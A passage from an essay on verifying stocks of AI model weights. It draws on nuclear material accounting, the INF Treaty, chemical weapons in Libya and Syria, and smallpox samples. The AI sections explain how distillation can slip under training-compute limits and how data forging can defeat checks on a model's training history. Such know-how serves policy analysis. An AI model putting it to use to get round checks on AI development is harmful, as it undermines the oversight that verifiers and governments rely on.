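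Another of their ideas does apply to stray copies. The trust would plant secret pairs of prompts and replies in the training data, so that a model trained on the data would answer each planted prompt with its planted reply. According to research they cite, changing 0.01% of an image dataset can make a model give a chosen caption to a chosen image. An exact copy of the model would carry these marks, and an altered one might too, which would help a verifier recognise a copy once it was found. The marks wouldn't help her count copies, because every copy would have the same ones. Chan and colleagues also say it is unclear whether any method meets all their requirements, which include that developers can't easily find the marks and that the marks don't make the model worse.

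### From "no run" to "no model"

A model that takes more than $10^{26}$ operations to train can only come from a run of that size. If checks on training make the verifier confident that no undeclared run exceeded this limit, it can be equally confident that nobody it monitors has trained an undeclared model of that size. The declared runs then give it a complete list of the large models, with a hash for each, but it doesn't know how many copies exist.

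Such a list is useful because any hidden copy of a large model must be a copy of a listed model or a modified version of one. The verifier can have each listed model tested on the trusted cluster to get some idea of what a hidden copy could do. If only one of three listed models gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, the parties know which weights most need guarding.

However, the list omits models that existed before monitoring began. Someone could also train a model on chips that the verifier doesn't monitor, so the conclusion holds only for models too large for those chips. A fine-tuning job is usually far below the limit, so the list contains original models but not all of their variants.

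A country with no AI chips can pass every check on its training and still hold a bought or stolen copy of someone else's model. The verifier can use the list to work out which models might be in that country only if the list includes the runs of every party able to train them.

### Distillation

A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, the developer puts a large number of questions to an existing model (the teacher) and trains a new model (the student) on the answers.

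Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes roughly two. If the example model is the teacher and writes a trillion tokens of answers, it uses about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Training a student with 100 billion weights on those answers takes another $6 \times 10^{23}$. Each figure is 2% or less of the $10^{26}$ limit in the sample clause, and 1,000 chips of the kind in the example could train the student in about 17 days.

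So there may be no training run that must be reported and no file whose hash matches a known model's. The student's developer may not even have to steal anything, since it needs only the teacher's answers, which a paying customer can get. Perfect security for the weights wouldn't prevent this, although the teacher's owner might notice a customer who requested a trillion tokens.

How much the student learns has to be measured, but a model a tenth the size will usually fall short of its teacher. Chan and colleagues worried that a related practice, training on text written by models, would weaken their trust's bargaining position. They cited early findings that such text could provide a significant part of the benefit of human text, and expected it to improve as models did. Those findings show that training on a model's output can work well, but they don't measure how much of a particular teacher's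 ability the student acquires.

Distillation therefore weakens the inference from "no run" to "no model". The verifier can still rule out an undeclared model that needed $10^{26}$ operations of its own, but not a smaller model that got much of its ability from a run of that size. An agreement could count the teacher's training towards the student's total, but the verifier would then have to catch violations that need only a few hundred chips for a couple of months, and existing proposals for monitoring chips aren't designed to detect anything that small.

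### The same weights from different data

A record of training doesn't show where the weights are, but the weights might show how they were trained. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly because of privacy law. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company may already have trained a model on that data. Retraining from scratch without it is expensive, so researchers in a field called machine unlearning look for cheaper ways to make a model forget the data.

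Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*) found that a company can't use a model's weights to prove that the model has forgotten some of its training data, because a developer can reach the same weights from different data. Each training step averages the changes computed from a batch of examples, and two different batches can produce almost the same change. A dishonest company can go through its training log, find every step that used the disputed data, and substitute a batch without that data that gives nearly the same result. The company leaves the checkpoints as they were. Anyone who re-runs the altered log will reproduce them within the allowed tolerance, although the company hasn't retrained anything. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

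Large batches make forging easier because their averages bunch together. If the changes called for by single examples have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the probability that the average of a batch of $b$ examples lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the overall mean is at most

$\dfrac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. Two batches within $\varepsilon$ of the mean are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so a verifier with a tolerance of $2\varepsilon$ would accept either in place of the other. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, a developer could replace some datasets with others that share no examples with them. They conclude that "there is no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights", and that a company can prove only that it followed a particular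 procedure, which outsiders can audit.

They also tried forging in practice, on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, a simple random search found substitutes that reproduced the recorded weights to within about $10^{-6}$. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors from existing forging attacks with the hardware noise in honest re-runs of training, on several types of network. The forging errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who set the tolerance at the level of the noise would catch them. Other researchers had wanted to allow no error at all, since existing attacks never match exactly. Suliman and colleagues reply that this is realistic only when the verifier has the original hardware and software, which a trusted cluster shared by two rival governments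 may not have.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives verifiers some further theoretical encouragement. It calculates what share of possible data points could serve as forgeries. Under certain mathematical conditions, and for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the share shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of values in a data point, and $r$ is, roughly, the number of directions in which the point can change with little effect on the training step. For simple linear regression $r$ is 2, so with ten values per point, a tolerance ten times tighter lowers the upper limit on the share by a factor of 10,000. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests might detect. The paper leaves open what happens when a forger spreads the work over many steps.

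Thudi and colleagues recommended instead proving that the procedure was followed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known forging attacks.

These replies make forging look harder than it did in 2021, but they all depend on a log or a proof of the procedure, and none works out a model's history from its weights. Committing to the order of the data in advance also makes forging much harder. But if an inspector finds an unlisted model at site C and nobody can produce a transcript for it, she can test what the model does but can't prove from the weights which data went into it.

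## Nuclear material: checking stocks as well as production

Nuclear inspectors need to know how much enriched uranium and plutonium a country has made and where all of it is now. A verifier wants to know much the same two things about AI models, but for nuclear material the first answer helps inspectors check the second. A kilogram of plutonium, unlike a model's weights, can be in only one place, so inspectors who know how much a country has produced also know how much they should find. The IAEA has checked such accounts since its first inspection in 1962, with mixed success.

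### The material balance

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts of its material, much as a warehouse does of its goods, and about once a year it measures everything it has. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, compares the accounts with the measurements using this equation:

$\text{MUF} = PB + X - Y - PE$

Here $PB$ is the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out, and $PE$ is the stock at the end. The first three terms give the amount that should be there. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is the difference between that amount and what the operator finds.

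For example, a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,940 kg and finish with 520 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is $500 + 8{,}000 - 7{,}940 - 520 = 40$ kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning that it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from that much, so the 40 kg missing on paper could be enough for five bombs.

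If 40 kg of plutonium is unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, most likely nobody has taken it. At a store that holds only complete fuel assemblies, inspectors can count them, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and pumps it through tanks and pipes, so the operator has to estimate the plutonium from volumes and concentrations. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for the balance at such a plant is 1%, a value that dates from the 1970s and was still in the 2022 glossary. For 8,000 kg a year, this gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 80 kg, so a MUF of 40 kg is within the expected measurement error.

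A reliable test has to avoid false alarms without missing real losses. Suppose that inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of the years in which nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds $1.645\sigma$, or about 132 kg. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, a loss has to be another $1.645\sigma$ above that level:

$1.645\sigma + 1.645\sigma = 3.29 \times 80 \approx 263$ kg.

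That is about 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg instead, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%.

Lyman (2005) describes the same formula in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and cites a 1990 estimate of 246 kg for the large Japanese plant at Rokkasho. Even a threshold of 8 kg may be too high. Cochran (2005) recalls in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that he and his colleagues had proposed cutting the IAEA's significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

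Operators can reduce the detectable loss by closing the balance more often. If the example plant did so every month with the same 1% uncertainty, each balance would cover 667 kg and the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. Repeating a measurement also does not reduce systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument.

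Discrepancies have taken years to resolve. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel plant where plutonium powder stuck to the equipment and the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator could measure the residue only to within about 15%, so even if all of the missing plutonium was in the equipment, the IAEA couldn't rule out the theft of a significant quantity. Bringing the figure below 10 kg took more than two years and $100 million of cleaning and new equipment.

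At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments were out of order, and nobody noticed the leak for about eight months. The plant's nuclear accountants discovered the loss in March 2005, because the amounts measured did not match the amounts that had supposedly arrived. The accounting would have been far too slow to stop a theft, but it did eventually reveal the loss.

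### Seals and cameras

Measuring everything is expensive even when the material is in neat containers. Suppose that a store has 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. The IAEA's glossary gives the number of containers that inspectors must check as

$n = N\,(1 - \beta^{1/D})$,

where $N$ is the number of containers, $D$ is the number that the thief would have to empty, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing all of them. For $N = 1{,}000$, $D = 4$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the answer is 528. Inspectors would have to measure more than half of the store on every visit.

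Inspectors can avoid most of this work by sealing a container once they have measured it. A simple seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the lid and is joined by a tag with unique markings. Nobody can open the lid without breaking the seal. More elaborate seals electronically record every opening and closing. If the seal and the container are both intact on the next visit, inspectors can rely on the old measurement. They have to check the container as well because a thief could cut through the bottom without touching the seal. Inspectors use cameras to monitor places that seals can't protect, such as the ponds that hold used reactor fuel.

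The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge, because the inspectors know what has happened to the material since they last measured it. In 2021 they checked about 27,900 seals. Seals sometimes break by accident, so a broken seal isn't proof of theft. When one breaks, the inspectors measure the material again. If all the plutonium is still there, nobody has taken any, even if the inspectors don't know what else happened while the seal was broken.

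### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounts and seals cover only the material that inspectors know about. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Iraq had joined the treaty, and until the 1991 Gulf War inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings outside their routine visits. Iraq's declarations had been largely correct but far from complete. Checking the declared material against the accounts could not have exposed the programme, because it mostly used undeclared material.

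The IAEA began reforms in 1993 so that it could check whether countries' declarations were complete, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept the protocol must report more, including on uranium mines and certain kinds of waste, and let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Plants can hardly avoid releasing such particles, and their composition can reveal what the plant has been making. By November 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, 134 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified such protocols.

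If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in one of these countries, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Inspectors can't be certain of this, because it implies that no illicit material or activity is hidden anywhere in the country. Lyman notes that the IAEA's head of safeguards had conceded that the protocol wouldn't ensure that inspectors found every hidden site. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor. A hidden plant of that size is much harder to find than the 50,000 chips of the example run. But it is still a building full of machines, and it may leave traces of uranium on its surfaces.

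### South Africa's old records

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its highly enriched uranium to the IAEA that autumn, but President F. W. de Klerk didn't reveal until March 1993 that the country had made weapons from it. Inspectors had to work out from old records how much uranium South Africa could have enriched, and whether it had declared all of it.

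Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount with a higher proportion of uranium-235 and a large amount with a lower one, known as tails. Together these contain all the uranium-235 that went in, so inspectors can work out how much enriched uranium a plant made from the natural uranium it processed and the tails left over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has processed 100,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 700 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors find 99,600 kg of tails at 0.4%, which contain about 398 kg. The plant must therefore have produced 400 kg of enriched uranium containing about 302 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors can look for that amount.

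The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the tails were really at 0.425%, they would contain 25 kg more uranium-235 and the product would contain 25 kg less, and 25 kg is the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. In South Africa, the first calculations left some uranium-235 apparently unaccounted for. After examining the enrichment plant's operating records in more detail, the IAEA reported in September 1993 that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

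This is weaker than a finding that no hidden stock exists, because "consistent" allows for errors in the calculation. It also depended on unusual cooperation from South Africa, which wanted other countries to believe it and gave inspectors access to sites, records and former staff. The same calculation would have left much more doubt about a government that had destroyed or falsified its records.

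### Iran's missing stock

Iran is the closest case to verifying where weights are, because inspectors had monitored production and then lost track of the uranium. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), they inspected almost daily until June 2025. On 13 June, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began, as CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported. That stockpile contains at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is consistent with the usual claim that it could make about ten bombs.

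Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. In November 2025 the IAEA told its members that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the material there. It also asked for the special report that Iran's safeguards agreement requires after an event such as an attack or an earthquake, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the fighting wound down in April. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to the other key facilities.

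The Business Times reported that, according to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, inspectors still can't verify where the 440.9 kg is or what state it is in. They also don't know where another 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium is. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but 17 months had passed by the date of the report. It estimates that a well-prepared country could turn uranium compounds of this kind into bomb components in one to three weeks.

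None of this is evidence that Iran has moved the material. In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that it was still near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. But inspectors have never seen that plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors already had fewer ways to look for undeclared sites.

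Iran says that talks on restarting inspections can't resume while Donald Trump threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not that is true, an attacker could use a list of where a country keeps its most sensitive material to choose targets. A government asked to declare every site that holds its most capable models might object for the same reason.

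Even so, the production record limits how much 60% enriched uranium Iran can have. The declared plants had made about 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025, and hiding or moving it cannot increase that amount. Iran could make more from its lower-enriched uranium, but it would need working centrifuges and time. If inspectors returned and weighed 440.9 kg, they would know that nobody had taken any to another site. If they weighed 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain roughly one significant quantity, and they would have to find out whether the bombing had destroyed it or someone had removed it.

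A record of the example run would set no such limit on copies of the model.

### A ban on new production

Diplomats have argued for three decades about a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate to negotiate a cut-off treaty, but left open whether it would cover existing stocks. The negotiations have made little progress. Pakistan has blocked them for many years, arguing that a ban on future production alone would make India's advantage permanent. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have already stopped producing such material for weapons, so a ban limited to production would require little change from them.

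The dispute even affects the treaty's name. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2008), a group of independent experts, writes FM(C)T, with the C for "cut-off" in brackets, because a treaty could also deal with existing material.

Leaving stocks out makes verification easier because inspectors could concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing plants, most of which they already know about. Some of the stocks are inside warheads and submarine fuel whose designs are secret, and the accounts go back to the 1940s. In 1996 the US Department of Energy reported that it had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium and could not account for 2.8 tonnes of it. The gap equals 350 significant quantities, although the department attributed it to measurement and accounting problems.

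Existing stocks of nuclear material are so large that a ban on production would do little to limit what their owners can build. The world has more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly in Russia and the United States, and a treaty that covered only new production would let countries keep all of it.

A limit on training runs is similar to a cut-off treaty for nuclear material, and countries without advanced models could object to it for the same reason Pakistan objects to the treaty. It is also a weaker restriction, because anyone who already has a model can still copy it, and running it doesn't use it up. A stock of plutonium can't grow once production stops, and every explosion uses some of it. Models lose much of their value when better ones appear, but a ban on training would slow that loss.

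### Nuclear accounting applied to AI

Suppose the developer of the example model kept a balance of its copies. If it counted two at the start of the year and two at the end, and recorded none added or removed, the material unaccounted for (MUF) would be $2 + 0 - 0 - 2 = 0$. The MUF would still be zero if an engineer had secretly made a third copy.

A nuclear material balance can change an inspector's mind about large losses. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has taken 263 kg from the reprocessing plant, a year without an alarm lowers her estimate to about 1.3%, since a theft of that size would have set off the alarm 95% of the time. If she suspects a theft of 8 kg, the same result lowers her estimate only from 20% to 19.8%. A large plant's annual accounts are almost as useless for detecting the loss of a single bomb's worth of material as they would be for model weights. Inspectors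 there depend heavily on seals, cameras and their own presence.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) complains that people writing about AI often move between IAEA safeguards and arms control without distinguishing them. Safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, governments check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. Material balances are a safeguards method, but an AI agreement between the United States and China would be closer to arms control, and both governments might refuse the kind of inspections that countries without nuclear weapons accept.

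In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She rates these equivalents on how hard they would be to build, who would have to cooperate, who would want them and how soon they could work. She takes no position on whether AI needs its own IAEA.

She gives her highest rating to a database of public information about AI, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. It would collect news, company announcements, scientific papers, leaks and shipping data, and independent researchers could start it without permission. Such a database might help a verifier notice if someone openly offered a stolen model, but not if they kept it secret. She gives voluntary reporting by developers a middling rating because it depends on their goodwill.

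Nuclear operators must submit a complete list of the material at each plant, which the IAEA uses in its material balance. Krawec's closest equivalent is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, storage and cooling systems. She rates it low because it would need an international body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists.

Such accounts would work better for chips than for dissolved plutonium, because inspectors can count chips. A data centre that starts the year with 60,000 chips, receives 5,000 and retires 2,000 should have 63,000. If inspectors find 62,990, ten are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. The accounts would also cover the data centre's storage drives, but not the files on them.

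## Missiles, chemical weapons and virus stocks

Inspectors can count missiles, so they should be easier to verify than plutonium dissolved in acid. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention later agreed to destroy their chemical weapons, and the World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded almost every laboratory that held smallpox virus to give it up. Most of the evidence in these cases was about a process, such as destroying missiles in front of inspectors. Governments used that evidence to judge what stocks were left, and in each case something turned up that was missing from the declarations.

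### Counting missiles and watching the factory

The Soviet and American governments gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites and counted what was there. They then watched each country blow up, burn, crush or launch its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a chapter of an official history, records that by the end of May 1991 both countries had eliminated everything they had declared. The total was 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

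Inspectors could also return to listed sites at short notice. The host had nine hours to get them there, and up to ten inspectors could stay for at most 24 hours. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. Neither could visit unlisted sites. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time but backed away when the Soviet Union accepted, partly because American agencies and companies didn't want Soviet inspectors in their secret buildings.

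According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the Soviet Union suggested early in the talks that each side be limited to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft. A complete ban was easier to check. Once the banned missiles had been destroyed, a photograph of a single remaining one would prove a violation, whereas proving a violation of a ceiling would have required showing that the total exceeded the limit. For the same reason, a ban on every copy of a model would be easier to enforce than a clause that allows copies only at sites A and B.

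The treaty also banned production, which caused a problem at Votkinsk, a missile plant near the Urals. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile with three warheads, and would keep assembling the SS-25, a permitted one with a single warhead and a range of 10,500 kilometres. Soviet negotiators called the missiles they would keep making "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable" with the SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the two missiles' first stages as identical. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors watch the gate and perimeter at Votkinsk around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

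Missiles left Votkinsk without their warheads, so the inspectors at the gate couldn't use radiation to tell them apart. Instead, they had a large X-ray machine called CargoScan to scan the railcars. In March 1990, a missile left the plant while the two sides were still arguing about whether CargoScan was ready. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes this as a rare low point for the treaty. The two governments agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

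At bases that had switched from SS-20s to SS-25s, the Americans worried that a sealed canister might hold an SS-20 instead of an SS-25. These missiles had their warheads in place, and the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases to set a benchmark. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while their Soviet escorts recorded the same data. A canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark; otherwise the Soviets had to open it. If neutron output rises roughly in proportion to the number of warheads, an SS-20 would read about 200% above the SS-25 benchmark, so the tolerance left plenty of room for measurement error.

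A cheat could in principle have put a single warhead on a hidden SS-20. But inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened, regardless of the readings. If one canister in nine held an SS-20, each visit had an 11% chance of exposing it this way, and the chance over 20 visits was $1 - (8/9)^{20}$, or about 91%.

These methods could identify a particular missile, and guarding the gate of one factory showed what left it after July 1988. Neither could show how many SS-20s the Soviet Union had built before then. It declared about 650, but some American intelligence analysts had estimated many more.

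The most awkward discovery was that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had dozens of SS-23 missiles, which the Soviet Union had supplied without mentioning them in the negotiations. This emerged in 1990, as communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union argued that the missiles belonged to its allies and that the treaty didn't cover them, while the US government accused it of bad faith. The developer of the example model could exploit the same gap by giving an ally a copy of the weights before declaring sites A and B.

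The inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, Russia said the missile's range was too short for the treaty to apply. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia refused to let American inspectors look at the missile in December 2018. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?* (2025) reported that Russia had abandoned its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

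### Do hidden stocks decay?

Supporters of the INF Treaty argued that a government could perhaps hide missiles or keep them reliable, but would struggle to do both. Solid rocket fuel cracks with age, electronics fail, and an army that means to rely on a missile has to test it, replace its parts and keep crews in practice. The treaty banned test flights and required both sides to destroy launchers and support equipment. Satellites and radar can detect test flights and have some chance of spotting training.

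Suppose a government hid 100 missiles and 10% of those still working failed each year. After ten years about 35 would work, and without test flights the government couldn't be sure which. The argument has limits even for missiles, since 35 nuclear missiles are still a lot. The Soviet Union could also legally test the SS-25 and train crews on it, and some of that experience would have carried over to a hidden SS-20.

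Weights don't need this kind of upkeep. A portable drive can fail, but its owner can keep two. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both that year is 0.04%. A failed drive is also cheap to replace, and the owner can use the published hash to confirm that the hidden copy is undamaged.

Secret testing is easy too. A party could test a hidden copy indoors on a dozen chips, but it would hardly need to, because the permitted copies at sites A and B behave identically. The staff who run those copies would also know how to run the hidden one. If an agreement required the parties to delete every copy, staff would gradually lose practice, but the hidden file would work as well as ever after 20 years, provided its owner had kept the software and some suitable chips.

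A hidden model can still become outdated, and its owner needs chips to use it on a large scale. Running 1,000 copies of the example model at once would take at least 10,000 chips, which a verifier who tracks chips might notice. The argument about decay is therefore somewhat reassuring about how widely a party could use a hidden model, but not about how long it could keep one.

### Chemical weapons in Libya and Syria

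Impure sarin can lose much of its strength within months, while mustard agent can stay dangerous for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this in July 2023. Inspectors could be confident about what was destroyed, but not that members had declared everything they had.

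Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and chemicals for making more weapons. It had destroyed roughly half of the mustard agent when the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in 2011. After he fell, the new government told the OPCW about several hundred shells filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi's government had never declared. OPCW inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years, and their findings about the declared stocks were correct.

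Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites and, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation removed the chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader* (2025) points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, though some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

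Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration, and their discoveries had led Syria to amend it 17 times by September 2021, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). Inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and settled only seven of them by May 2026. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) warned that the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

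After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new government began to help the inspectors. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been part of the programme. If all of them were, the declaration omitted about four sites in five. Inspectors visited just over 20 locations between March 2025 and May 2026, with a pause for security reasons. At that pace, visiting another hundred would take nearly six years.

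Inspectors in Syria found chemical agents in deteriorated barrels under the soil. They learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The Syrian army is investigating the disappearance. In May 2026, 12 years after Syria's declared chemicals were removed, a team discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

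Syria corrected its declaration in June 2026, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August inspectors verified that it had destroyed 42 of the bombs. This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The Syrian Network for Human Rights noted that the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July even though 19 issues were still open. The search continues, and in early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported.

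The inspectors couldn't find Syria's hidden weapons while Assad was in power, but for more than a decade they rightly refused to call its declaration accurate and complete, because their samples, documents and interviews didn't match it. A chemical weapons programme employs many people and leaves residues in tanks and soil. Copying a file of weights leaves far less evidence, so a verifier might have no reason to doubt a false declaration.

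### Inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including undeclared sites, and the accused country can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote against it within 12 hours.

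No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one has to name a place, which may reveal what its spies know. If inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence, even if it has moved the weapons. It might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's military bases or chemical companies. Governments have preferred to raise their suspicions in private. The right to challenge may still deter some cheating, since no site is formally off limits, but it probably deters less the longer nobody uses it.

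The timetable would also give a cheat time to prepare. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and can take up to 108 hours after that to let them into the site, so it may have five days. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave, but they can't search people or their private cars.

Five days may not be enough to clean a chemical plant, where inspectors can sample pipes, drains and soil, but it is plenty of time to carry a terabyte of weights out in a pocket and overwrite the original drive. A challenge inspection for AI would need much shorter notice and a right to search people, and the accuser would still have to know which building to name.

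### Smallpox and the forgotten boxes

Smallpox virus is the closest of these cases to model weights, because anyone with a small sample and a suitable laboratory can grow more. A material balance can't detect a missing litre of virus when the holder can replace it. Weights are easier to copy than a virus, which takes living cells and skilled staff to grow and can mutate. Each copy of the weights is exact. If every copy of the example model were copied once per round, one copy would become 1,024 after ten rounds, which would take a little over two hours.

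In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories were known to hold the smallpox virus. WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to one of a few approved centres. The request became more urgent in 1978, when a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a laboratory in her building. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. By the mid-1980s, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow officially held the virus. The Moscow collection later moved to the Vector institute in Siberia.

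WHO inspected some laboratories but relied heavily on written statements from the others. A laboratory could write that it had destroyed its samples, but WHO couldn't check that the laboratory had found them all. The list of two sites didn't limit quantities of virus either. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tonnes of smallpox virus for weapons.

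On 1 July 2014 a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was preparing to move out of a laboratory on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. At the back of a shared cold room he found 12 cardboard boxes that weren't his. They held 327 glass vials, including six labeled as forms of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The CDC confirmed that all six contained variola DNA and grew live virus from two.

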